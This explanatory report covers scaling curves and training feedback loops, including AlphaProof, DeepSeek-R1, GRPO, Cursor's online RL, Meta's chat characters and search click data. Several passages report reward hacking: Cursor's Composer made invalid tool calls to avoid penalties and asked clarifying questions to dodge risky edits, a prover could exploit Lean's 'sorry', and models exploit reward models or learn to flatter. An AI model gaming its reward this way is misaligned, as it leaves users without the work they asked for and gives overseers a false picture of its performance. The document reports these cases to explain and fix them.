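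If R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the fraction at C = C_mid is 1/2, so the score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.40. At four times C_mid, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and the score is 0.52. At sixteen times C_mid, the score is about 0.58. The first fourfold increase in C adds 0.12, and the second adds only about 0.06. If B were 2, the score would already reach 0.58 at four times C_mid, but the ceiling would still be 0.6.

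Well beyond C_mid, this curve has nearly the same form as the power law for loss. The distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), just as the reducible error shrinks in proportion to C^(−α).

Performance levels off partly because of how these systems learn. Khatri and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This almost never happens when the model solves a problem half the time, but at a 99% success rate, all 16 answers are right in about 85% of groups. The researchers raised the ceiling by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

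*Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a simplified model of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to derive a curve in which reward rises and then levels off. When fitted to training runs of three language models, the curve accounts for at least 91% of the variation in reward. This supports the general shape, though closely fitting a finished run is easier than predicting a run in advance.

Khatri and colleagues did make forecasts, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. For Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, they extended a fit from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast again matched closely. Three repeated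 runs that used less computing power suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

The choice of formula made a large difference to the predicted ceiling. When the team fitted an ordinary power law to nearly the same part of the long run, the ceiling was 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early measurements, it fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times.

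These forecasts are less impressive than the GPU-hours make them seem, because the models had already made most of their gains by the end of the fitted stretch. With the long run's fitted values, C_mid ≈ 10,900 GPU-hours and B = 1.70, the formula puts the model at about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested whether the score would stay near a plateau that was already visible. The Scout model had likewise made about 90% of its gain by the end of its fitted stretch.

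Forecasting from the steep part of the curve is harder. Shen and colleagues warn in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the runs last long enough to reach it. Most of their own runs covered only the early part of the curve, where many different ceilings fit the measurements about equally well.

The ceiling also depends on how the developers train the model. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise numbers in the network's final layer. Allowing longer answers raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, but C_mid rose more than fourfold, so the run with longer answers scored lower at first. Scout, the larger model, had a ceiling of 0.71. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that no further improvement on the task is possible, unless it can be checked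 against an independent standard such as the perfect solver for Connect Four.

Some training methods never reached a plateau that could be fitted. The team's starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit. The successful forecasts apply to methods the researchers had already selected for stability.

### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

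A model's average performance can improve smoothly even when individual abilities appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those it needs most often. Neumann and Gros explain this idea in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) and test it on board games.

Suppose the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/n², and a model has learned the 1,000 most common skills. The total frequency of the skills it lacks is roughly proportional to 1/1,000. If a larger model learns 2,000, that total is roughly proportional to 1/2,000. The average error halves when the number of learned skills doubles, which is a power law, even though each skill is learned all at once. If the frequencies fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^1.05, the error would follow a power law with an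 exponent of 0.05.

Neumann and Gros found some of the pattern that this theory requires. In Connect Four and Pentago, a few positions came up very often and most were rare, and their frequencies roughly followed a power law. In Connect Four, the networks also made smaller errors on common positions than on rare ones, even though the common ones are harder for a conventional search program. But the errors grew gradually from common to rare positions, without the sharp step that the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that positions aren't separate skills, since learning about one helps with others.

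Other jumps come from the way people measure performance. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model must get every step right to get credit. If its accuracy on each step is 60%, it solves 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of such problems. Raising the accuracy to 70%, 80% and 90% brings the share solved to about 3%, 11% and 35%. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to anyone who looked only at solved problems, even though accuracy on each step rose by the same amount each time.

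Experiments by Zheng and colleagues show that the choice of measure can greatly affect forecasts. They fitted the same type of straight line to the average game scores and Elo ratings of the same programs. In Craftax, the average score didn't fit the line well and the forecast for the next tenfold increase was far off, while the Elo forecast missed by only 44 points. Rewards in Craftax come in lumps of different sizes, so equal amounts of learning can change the score by very different amounts. In Hex, Jones had looked for sudden spikes in Elo that might have indicated that a program had discovered a key idea, but found none.

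A better measure can't remove every irregularity. In Craftax, a smaller network temporarily outperformed a larger one at around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. The researchers think this was because the programs were switching from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to the next level. A program that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, and a small network can play more frames with the same computing power.

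Neumann and Gros found that in checkers and Oware, a West African game in which players capture seeds, Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell and did not recover. The Oware networks had not reached the ceiling of perfect play, because others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. The largest Oware networks had become better at simple positions near the end of the game and worse at openings, which matter more for winning. A scaling law fitted only to the smaller networks would not have predicted the decline.

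Language models show the same variety across tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe that while the average loss falls smoothly, accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. They trained a separate neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's earlier results and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve based on the average loss.

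### Why a curve predicts only its own kind of test

The ceiling in a scaling law is an average over a particular set of problems. Suppose a test is half algebra, on which a model will eventually score 0.9, and half geometry, on which it will never pass 0.3. A curve fitted to the whole test would correctly give a ceiling of 0.6. On an exam with 20% algebra and 80% geometry, the same model would level off at 0.42. No one could predict this lower ceiling from the curve alone, because it was fitted to scores averaged across both subjects.

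Khatri and colleagues fitted their main curves to results on 1,000 problems held back at random from the collection used for training. This fairly tests whether the model memorised particular answers, but both sets contain the same kinds of problem in the same proportions. When they trained one model on mathematics and programming together, they needed a separate curve for each subject. The ceilings were similar, at 0.595 and 0.615, but the steepness B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for programming.

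Scores on an outside mathematics competition also rose with computing power in their longest runs, so the gains weren't confined to the training collection. But in runs that used fewer problems per training step, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-back problems kept improving. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also fitted a log-linear curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. Their forecasts of mathematics scores were reliable at about twice the computing power covered by the fit, but those for programming and planning were less so.

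## How do feedback loops work outside games?

The rules of chess determine who won, instantly and without error. Most other tasks have no such built-in check, so developers who want a feedback loop must find or build a verifier. The verifier may reject good outputs, which wastes computing power, or accept bad ones, which then become training data.

Suppose a share p of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is then

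pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt (t = 1) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01). If half the attempts are correct, 99% of the data it accepts is correct. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, that falls to about 50%, because the verifier sees far more wrong attempts. A small error rate therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which are the ones the model could learn something new from. With f = 0, as in a game, all the accepted data is correct, however rarely the model succeeds.

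### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proofs come closest to games. People can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, whose core program accepts the proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game.

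A position in this game consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a "tactic", a short command that carries out one step, such as splitting the goal "P and Q" into two separate goals. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. After a split, only the longest branch counts, which encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. If P needs three more tactics and Q needs seven, the position scores −7, not −10.

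AlphaProof applies expert iteration to mathematical proofs, using the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of chess. Its neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, proposes proof steps, called tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's uses these proposals and estimates to look for a proof. When Lean confirms a proof, its steps become training data, and the network learns to propose the tactics that the search found. AlphaProof discards failed attempts.

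Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof couldn't start from random play, because random tactics would almost never complete a proof. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained the network first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

A prover also needs a supply of theorems, and mathematicians had written relatively few problems in Lean. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language. The model translated each one in several ways, producing about 80 million Lean problems. The translations were often wrong. On 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, the model succeeded only 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still useful for training, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof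 can try to prove or disprove. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning run.

A scheduler selects the problems AlphaProof attempts. It favours new problems and those AlphaProof has solved in only some recent attempts, and it gives low priority to problems AlphaProof always or never solves. This keeps the difficulty close to the system's ability, much as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

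For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs another feedback loop after the main training has finished. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and a copy of the network trains on them. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems other than geometry and on problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students:

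| Average computing power per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computing power grows 360,000-fold, while the share of IMO problems solved doesn't quite double.

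At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Their conditions were easier than the contestants' in some ways, since experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution.

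AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement. It solved at most 20.3% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, with a success rate of 33.3% compared with 81.3% in algebra, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to learn from. Lean checks proofs equally well in both subjects, so a perfect verifier doesn't ensure equal progress across subjects.

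Later provers have gone further. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and two other systems each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam. Some provers have also written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Even Lean needs safeguards. Its keyword "sorry" lets users leave a gap in an unfinished proof, and a system rewarded for finishing proofs could exploit that. AlphaProof therefore rejects any tactic that relies on "sorry", and a final check confirms that each proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

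### Answers that a program can check

People write most mathematics in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. But many problems have a known final answer, and a simple program can compare a model's answer with it. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 paper by Zelikman and colleagues, built a feedback loop around this check.

As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) explains, STaR requires questions and correct answers but no worked solutions. A language model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The developers keep the attempts that end in the right answer, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat. The loss is −log π(y, r|x), where x is the question, r is the reasoning and y is the answer. This is the usual imitation loss, applied to the model's own successful attempts instead of an expert's examples.

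Because the check covers only the final answer, faulty reasoning can pass if it happens to reach the right answer. This is more likely when a question has few possible answers. A random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

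Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of the check as the reward, so the model can learn from wrong answers too. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a general language model, and gave it no example solutions. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format so that a program could find it. For programming problems, the verifier ran the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to keep its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections.

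During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

The model's answers also became much longer. It began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, although the researchers hadn't shown it how to do either. The feedback loop alone doesn't account for the whole rise in the score, because the score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps.

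### Learning from a group of answers

R1-Zero's training algorithm was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the others. The advantage of answer i, which has reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

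Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version of itself. Because the check scores only the whole answer, training makes the mistaken steps in a successful answer more probable along with the good ones.

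In general, if a share p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. A single success among eight answers gets +2.65, so the model learns strongly from a rare success. The average size of the advantages, ignoring their signs, is

2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when half the answers are correct and about 0.87 when two of eight are. When the answers are all correct or all wrong, every numerator in the formula for Aᵢ is zero, so the model learns nothing from such groups.

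Problems that are too hard or too easy waste computing power. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. The most useful problems are ones the model sometimes solves. As the model improves, these become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

STaR, by contrast, trains only on the correct answers in each group. If two of eight are correct, it trains on those two. If all eight are correct, it trains on all of them, even though the model has already mastered the problem. If none are correct, STaR, too, has nothing to learn from. Both methods therefore need a model that can already solve some of the problems, as DeepSeek-V3 Base could. This doesn't settle whether RLVR adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

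### When the verifier is another model

R1-Zero was good at reasoning problems but occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, and it performed poorly at tasks such as writing. Programs can't easily check the quality of an essay, so Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, partly with reward models, which are neural networks that score answers. One had learned to predict which of two answers DeepSeek-V3 would judge more helpful, and another to identify unsafe answers.

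R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, compared with R1-Zero's 24.7%. Several rounds of fine-tuning contributed to this gain, so it wasn't due to the reward models alone. Language models grade the answers in AlpacaEval, so some of the gain may also reflect a style that they tend to score highly. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, hardly higher than R1-Zero.

The researchers didn't use reward models for reasoning problems because they had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. They did use reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

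An accurate verifier can also be too slow. Software engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at these tasks.

### Confidence as a filter

Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, so a feedback loop can't wait for an experiment to check every prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, used the network's own confidence to check predictions instead. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call this process self-distillation in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

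Researchers first trained a network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of experimental results. They then used this network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, most of which had no known structure. They kept only the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch on these and the experimental structures.

AlphaFold estimates its accuracy for each amino acid on a scale from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy for 10,795 protein chains. The best-fitting line was

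true accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

A confidence of 90 therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of about 88.6 on average. The correlation between the two was 0.76, so confidence accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy, and some confident predictions were wrong.

The new network could learn from predictions that an identical network had already made because it had to reach the same structure with less information. It often saw only part of a protein and fewer of the related sequences that AlphaFold uses as evidence.

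The researchers also trained networks with one component removed at a time, to measure what each contributed. They report that self-distillation "considerably improves" accuracy, but that the network reaches high accuracy even when trained only on experimental structures. Self-distillation therefore explains only part of AlphaFold's success. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of structure prediction, AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

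*NeoaPred*, a system for predicting which protein fragments will provoke an immune response, used a similar filter. Its developers predicted 48,930 structures and kept 7,860, or about 16%, for retraining. This strict threshold removes many errors, but it also favours the kinds of structure the network already predicts well. No threshold can remove errors that the network makes with high confidence. The next network will learn these as if they were experimental results, and repeating the cycle may strengthen them. AlphaFold's self-distillation ran the loop only once, with real structures mixed in, so it provides little evidence of how many rounds such a filter could support.

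### Agents that use computers

A program can easily check whether a file has the right name, but it's harder to check whether someone has edited a presentation well. Developers who train agents to use ordinary software therefore combine automatic checks with judgements by people and other models.

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 operates computers by clicking, typing and running commands. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of training: continual pre-training on large amounts of varied data, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result.

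In each cycle, the latest model produces new attempts at tasks, and a validation function scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Passing attempts are added to the fine-tuning data. The rest go into continual pre-training, where the model can still learn from them how software responds to its actions, without their serving as examples to copy. The developers then retrain the model on the updated data. As the model improves, a larger share of its attempts passes, so the next cycle has more good examples.

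People also supplied some of the data. ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complicated tasks, while novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5 on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and outperformed its predecessor. But ByteDance had changed the data, the training algorithm and the software environment together, so it is unclear from the scores how much sorting the attempts contributed.

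*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about where the gains come from. The study started with Qwen-3.5-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters. A second model, the "annotator", found software demonstrations in online videos and broke them into reusable operations, such as applying a filter in a spreadsheet. It then combined the operations into new tasks, each with an automatic check.

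If the agent failed a task, the annotator identified the step where it had first gone wrong. The system restored the computer to a saved state from before that step, and the agent tried again with a description of the mistake. On tasks that combined ten operations in one application, the agent succeeded 89.1% of the time with this method, compared with 53.0% when it made the same number of retries from the beginning. On tasks with 40 operations across three applications, the rates were 49.8% and 14.6%. These rates are from training data collection, when the agent had hints it wouldn't get in a test.

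The researchers fine-tuned the model three times, adding 63,000, 38,000 and then 14,000 tasks. They used each version's failures to decide what to collect next, and always restarted from the original model with all the data so far. A final stage of reinforcement learning used about 12,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The researchers report these scores, alongside those of a newer general model of the same size:

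| Test | Qwen-3.5-27B (starting model) | CUA-Master | Qwen-3.8-27B (newer general model) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 14.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 19.1 |

The gain on OSWorld Verified was 25.6 points, but the newer general model did about as well as CUA-Master on both OSWorld tests, where agents work only through the graphical interface. CUA-Master's clearest advantage was on WeaveBench, which lets agents combine the graphical interface with typed commands.

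Yu and colleagues also varied the annotator, and stronger annotators consistently produced larger gains. The model still improved when each version annotated for the next, but the researchers call these gains "relatively limited". This suggests that much of the improvement came from knowledge the stronger annotator already had, and the human-made videos supplied more outside knowledge.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision. The definition allows help from teacher models, so CUA-Master would qualify even if its annotator were a stronger model. AlphaZero had no stronger teacher, so its results are much better evidence that a system can exceed the skill of everything it learned from.

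### Models that write their own problems

In most of these loops, people supplied the problems to be solved. R1-Zero needed questions with known answers, and AlphaProof's 80 million theorems began as problems in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues rank sources of training data by how much they depend on existing material. Selecting from existing data depends on such material most, followed by interacting with an environment, and then by having the model generate data itself.

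Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, combines the last two. One language model both writes programming problems and solves them. Running the code provides the correct answers, so people don't have to supply problems or solutions. The model earns a reward for writing problems that it solves only some of the time, and none for those it always or never solves. This gives it an incentive to keep writing problems at the edge of its ability, whereas AlphaProof's scheduler has to find such problems among existing ones.

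Unlike AlphaZero, Absolute Zero doesn't begin from nothing, because its starting model had already learned from human text, including a great deal of code. Running the code also doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. A model could write variation after variation on one kind of puzzle, all correct and suitably difficult, and improve at little else. Yu and colleagues cite this kind of narrowing as a reason to keep adding material from outside the loop.

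## How much do a product's users improve it?

A popular product's users keep bringing it new problems, which supply material from outside the training loop. This is the basis of a common business argument called the data flywheel, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product, which in turn attracts more users.

The loop could be weak even if each of these links is real. Suppose the data from 100 extra users improves the product enough to attract another 100g users, who in turn attract 100g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 100/(1 − g), which is 200 users when g is 0.5 and about 101 when g is 0.01. The total grows without limit only if g is at least 1.

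### One cycle at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next each time they type or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains Tab on users' responses to these suggestions.

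In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 when the chance is 40% and −0.15 when it is 10%, so in the second case showing nothing is better. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether the model could go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

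The update changes the model's parameters in proportion to

R(s, a) × ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the reward for action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. On average, these steps increase the expected reward, but only if the responses are to the current model's own suggestions. After an update, Cursor has responses only to the old model, so it deploys the new one and collects more. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in that time.

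The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about the same number from each, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This is a useful improvement, but the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion rather than how to write better code.

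*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it automatically for deterioration. In a controlled comparison, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are the company's own figures, reported without margins of error.

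Composer made much larger gains between versions. Techzine's *Cursor’s advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reports that Composer 1, 1.5 and 2 scored 38.0, 44.2 and 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's own test. Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so some of its ability came from that model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new training methods, and reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests check the result.

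Benchmark points can't be compared with percentages of edits kept, but Cursor's explanation of its larger gains is mostly about tasks that a program can check. The case for user feedback is that it supplies what simulations lack, since, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer.

### When users' responses reward the wrong thing

Composer's training produced two cases of reward hacking in the live product. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples never earned a negative reward. Ordinary failures did, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

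Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. If the reward measures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But both hacks occurred because the reward didn't measure what users wanted, and engineers had to notice and fix the problem.

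Part of the difficulty is that users seldom say whether they approve of a response. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes rules for inferring approval from a user's next message. Using a function that the assistant wrote counts as positive. Moving on to an unrelated request counts as neutral, and so does "Okay, next step" when "okay" is only a transition. The number of usable judgements may therefore be far smaller than the number of messages.

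### Meta's chat characters

Meta runs a slower loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after.

After each release, Meta collects conversations and removes private material, unsafe material and near-duplicates. Paid annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, and a preference model learns to predict their choices. Other models learn to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone will reply within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Meta fine-tunes the next chat model on high-scoring responses, then uses reinforcement learning to raise its score from the preference model.

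Paid annotators, rather than users, therefore provided the main reward. The researchers found users' reactions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, so they used them only to help select fine-tuning examples. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up would learn to flatter. They also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, which favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward, by contrast, encouraged too many questions.

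Meta tested each new version by giving it to a random group of users for seven days while another group kept the old one. "Breadth" measured how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measured the total engagement of those who used them. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the existing model by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. The preference model trained on user conversations rated its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. But breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations collected inside the company, the win rate was 43.7%. Training had raised the preference model's ratings without making the responses better for users. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

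Random assignment makes these tests good evidence that the new versions increased engagement, but they are much weaker evidence of greater capability. Letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, although a picture doesn't make the model better at conversation. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model it started from on all eight standard benchmarks the researchers compared, including 50.5% against 68.0% on competition mathematics and 66.6% against 86.0% on short programming tasks. This shows that training for engaging conversation can reduce other abilities, but it doesn't measure the effect of public feedback, because version 7 predates the public launch.

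The model did get better at part of its intended task. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, as judged by another language model. Deployment feedback might be expected to produce this kind of narrow improvement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other industries, where companies generally confine reinforcement learning in live products to one closely monitored component of an existing system.

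Meta's data also went out of date quickly. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in October's interactive chats only 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Adding October's data raised this to 64.4%. A large archive of old conversations may therefore be much less useful than its size suggests.

### Most of the remaining value is in rare cases

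Cursor and Meta each changed their models, data and training methods at the same time, so their results can't isolate the value of having more users. Search engines are a clearer test. They record which results people click for each query and use those records to rank results for later users.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Two research assistants and more than 500 online workers rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

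| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data on quality |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | still rising at 100% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | still rising at 100% |

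For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's, and four-fifths of its click data added almost nothing. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when all the data had been used. Rare queries make up 74% of the traffic, so they account for most of the difference between the search engines. The comparison with Google can't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms, but the experiment within Cliqz shows that data explains at least part of the difference.

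Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But their way of shrinking the data may exaggerate its value for the rarest queries. They multiplied each link's click count by the fraction of data kept, then rounded down. A link with one click therefore disappeared at 90% of the data, whereas a random 90% sample would usually have kept it. They also couldn't test the effect of having more data than Cliqz already had.

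Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied Microsoft's much larger search engine, Bing. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches for each query accumulated. They fitted

click-through rate = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where n is the number of earlier searches for the query and α is the starting rate. With their estimates of β = 0.0056 and θ = 0.9458, the curve is nearly logarithmic. Going from 1 search to 10 adds about 1.4 percentage points, from 10 to 100 about 1.6, and from 100 to 1,000 about 1.8.

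Each tenfold increase in data thus has a similar effect, as with the scaling laws for game-playing programs. The first nine additional searches add about 0.15 points each, but the 900 searches from 100 to 1,000 add only about 0.002 points each, nearly 80 times less. One more click therefore helps most on a query that hardly anyone has searched for. A larger user base mostly repeats popular queries, but its advantage comes from reaching rare ones more often.

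Allcott and colleagues use this curve to predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, a relative gain of about 5.5%. They call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their study. It extrapolates from new queries to established ones, and assumes that more data affects clicks only by changing the results or their order. An experiment in China supports the rough size of the effect. Klein and colleagues report that the click-through rate on a smaller search engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6% when researchers removed its access to data from the market leader.

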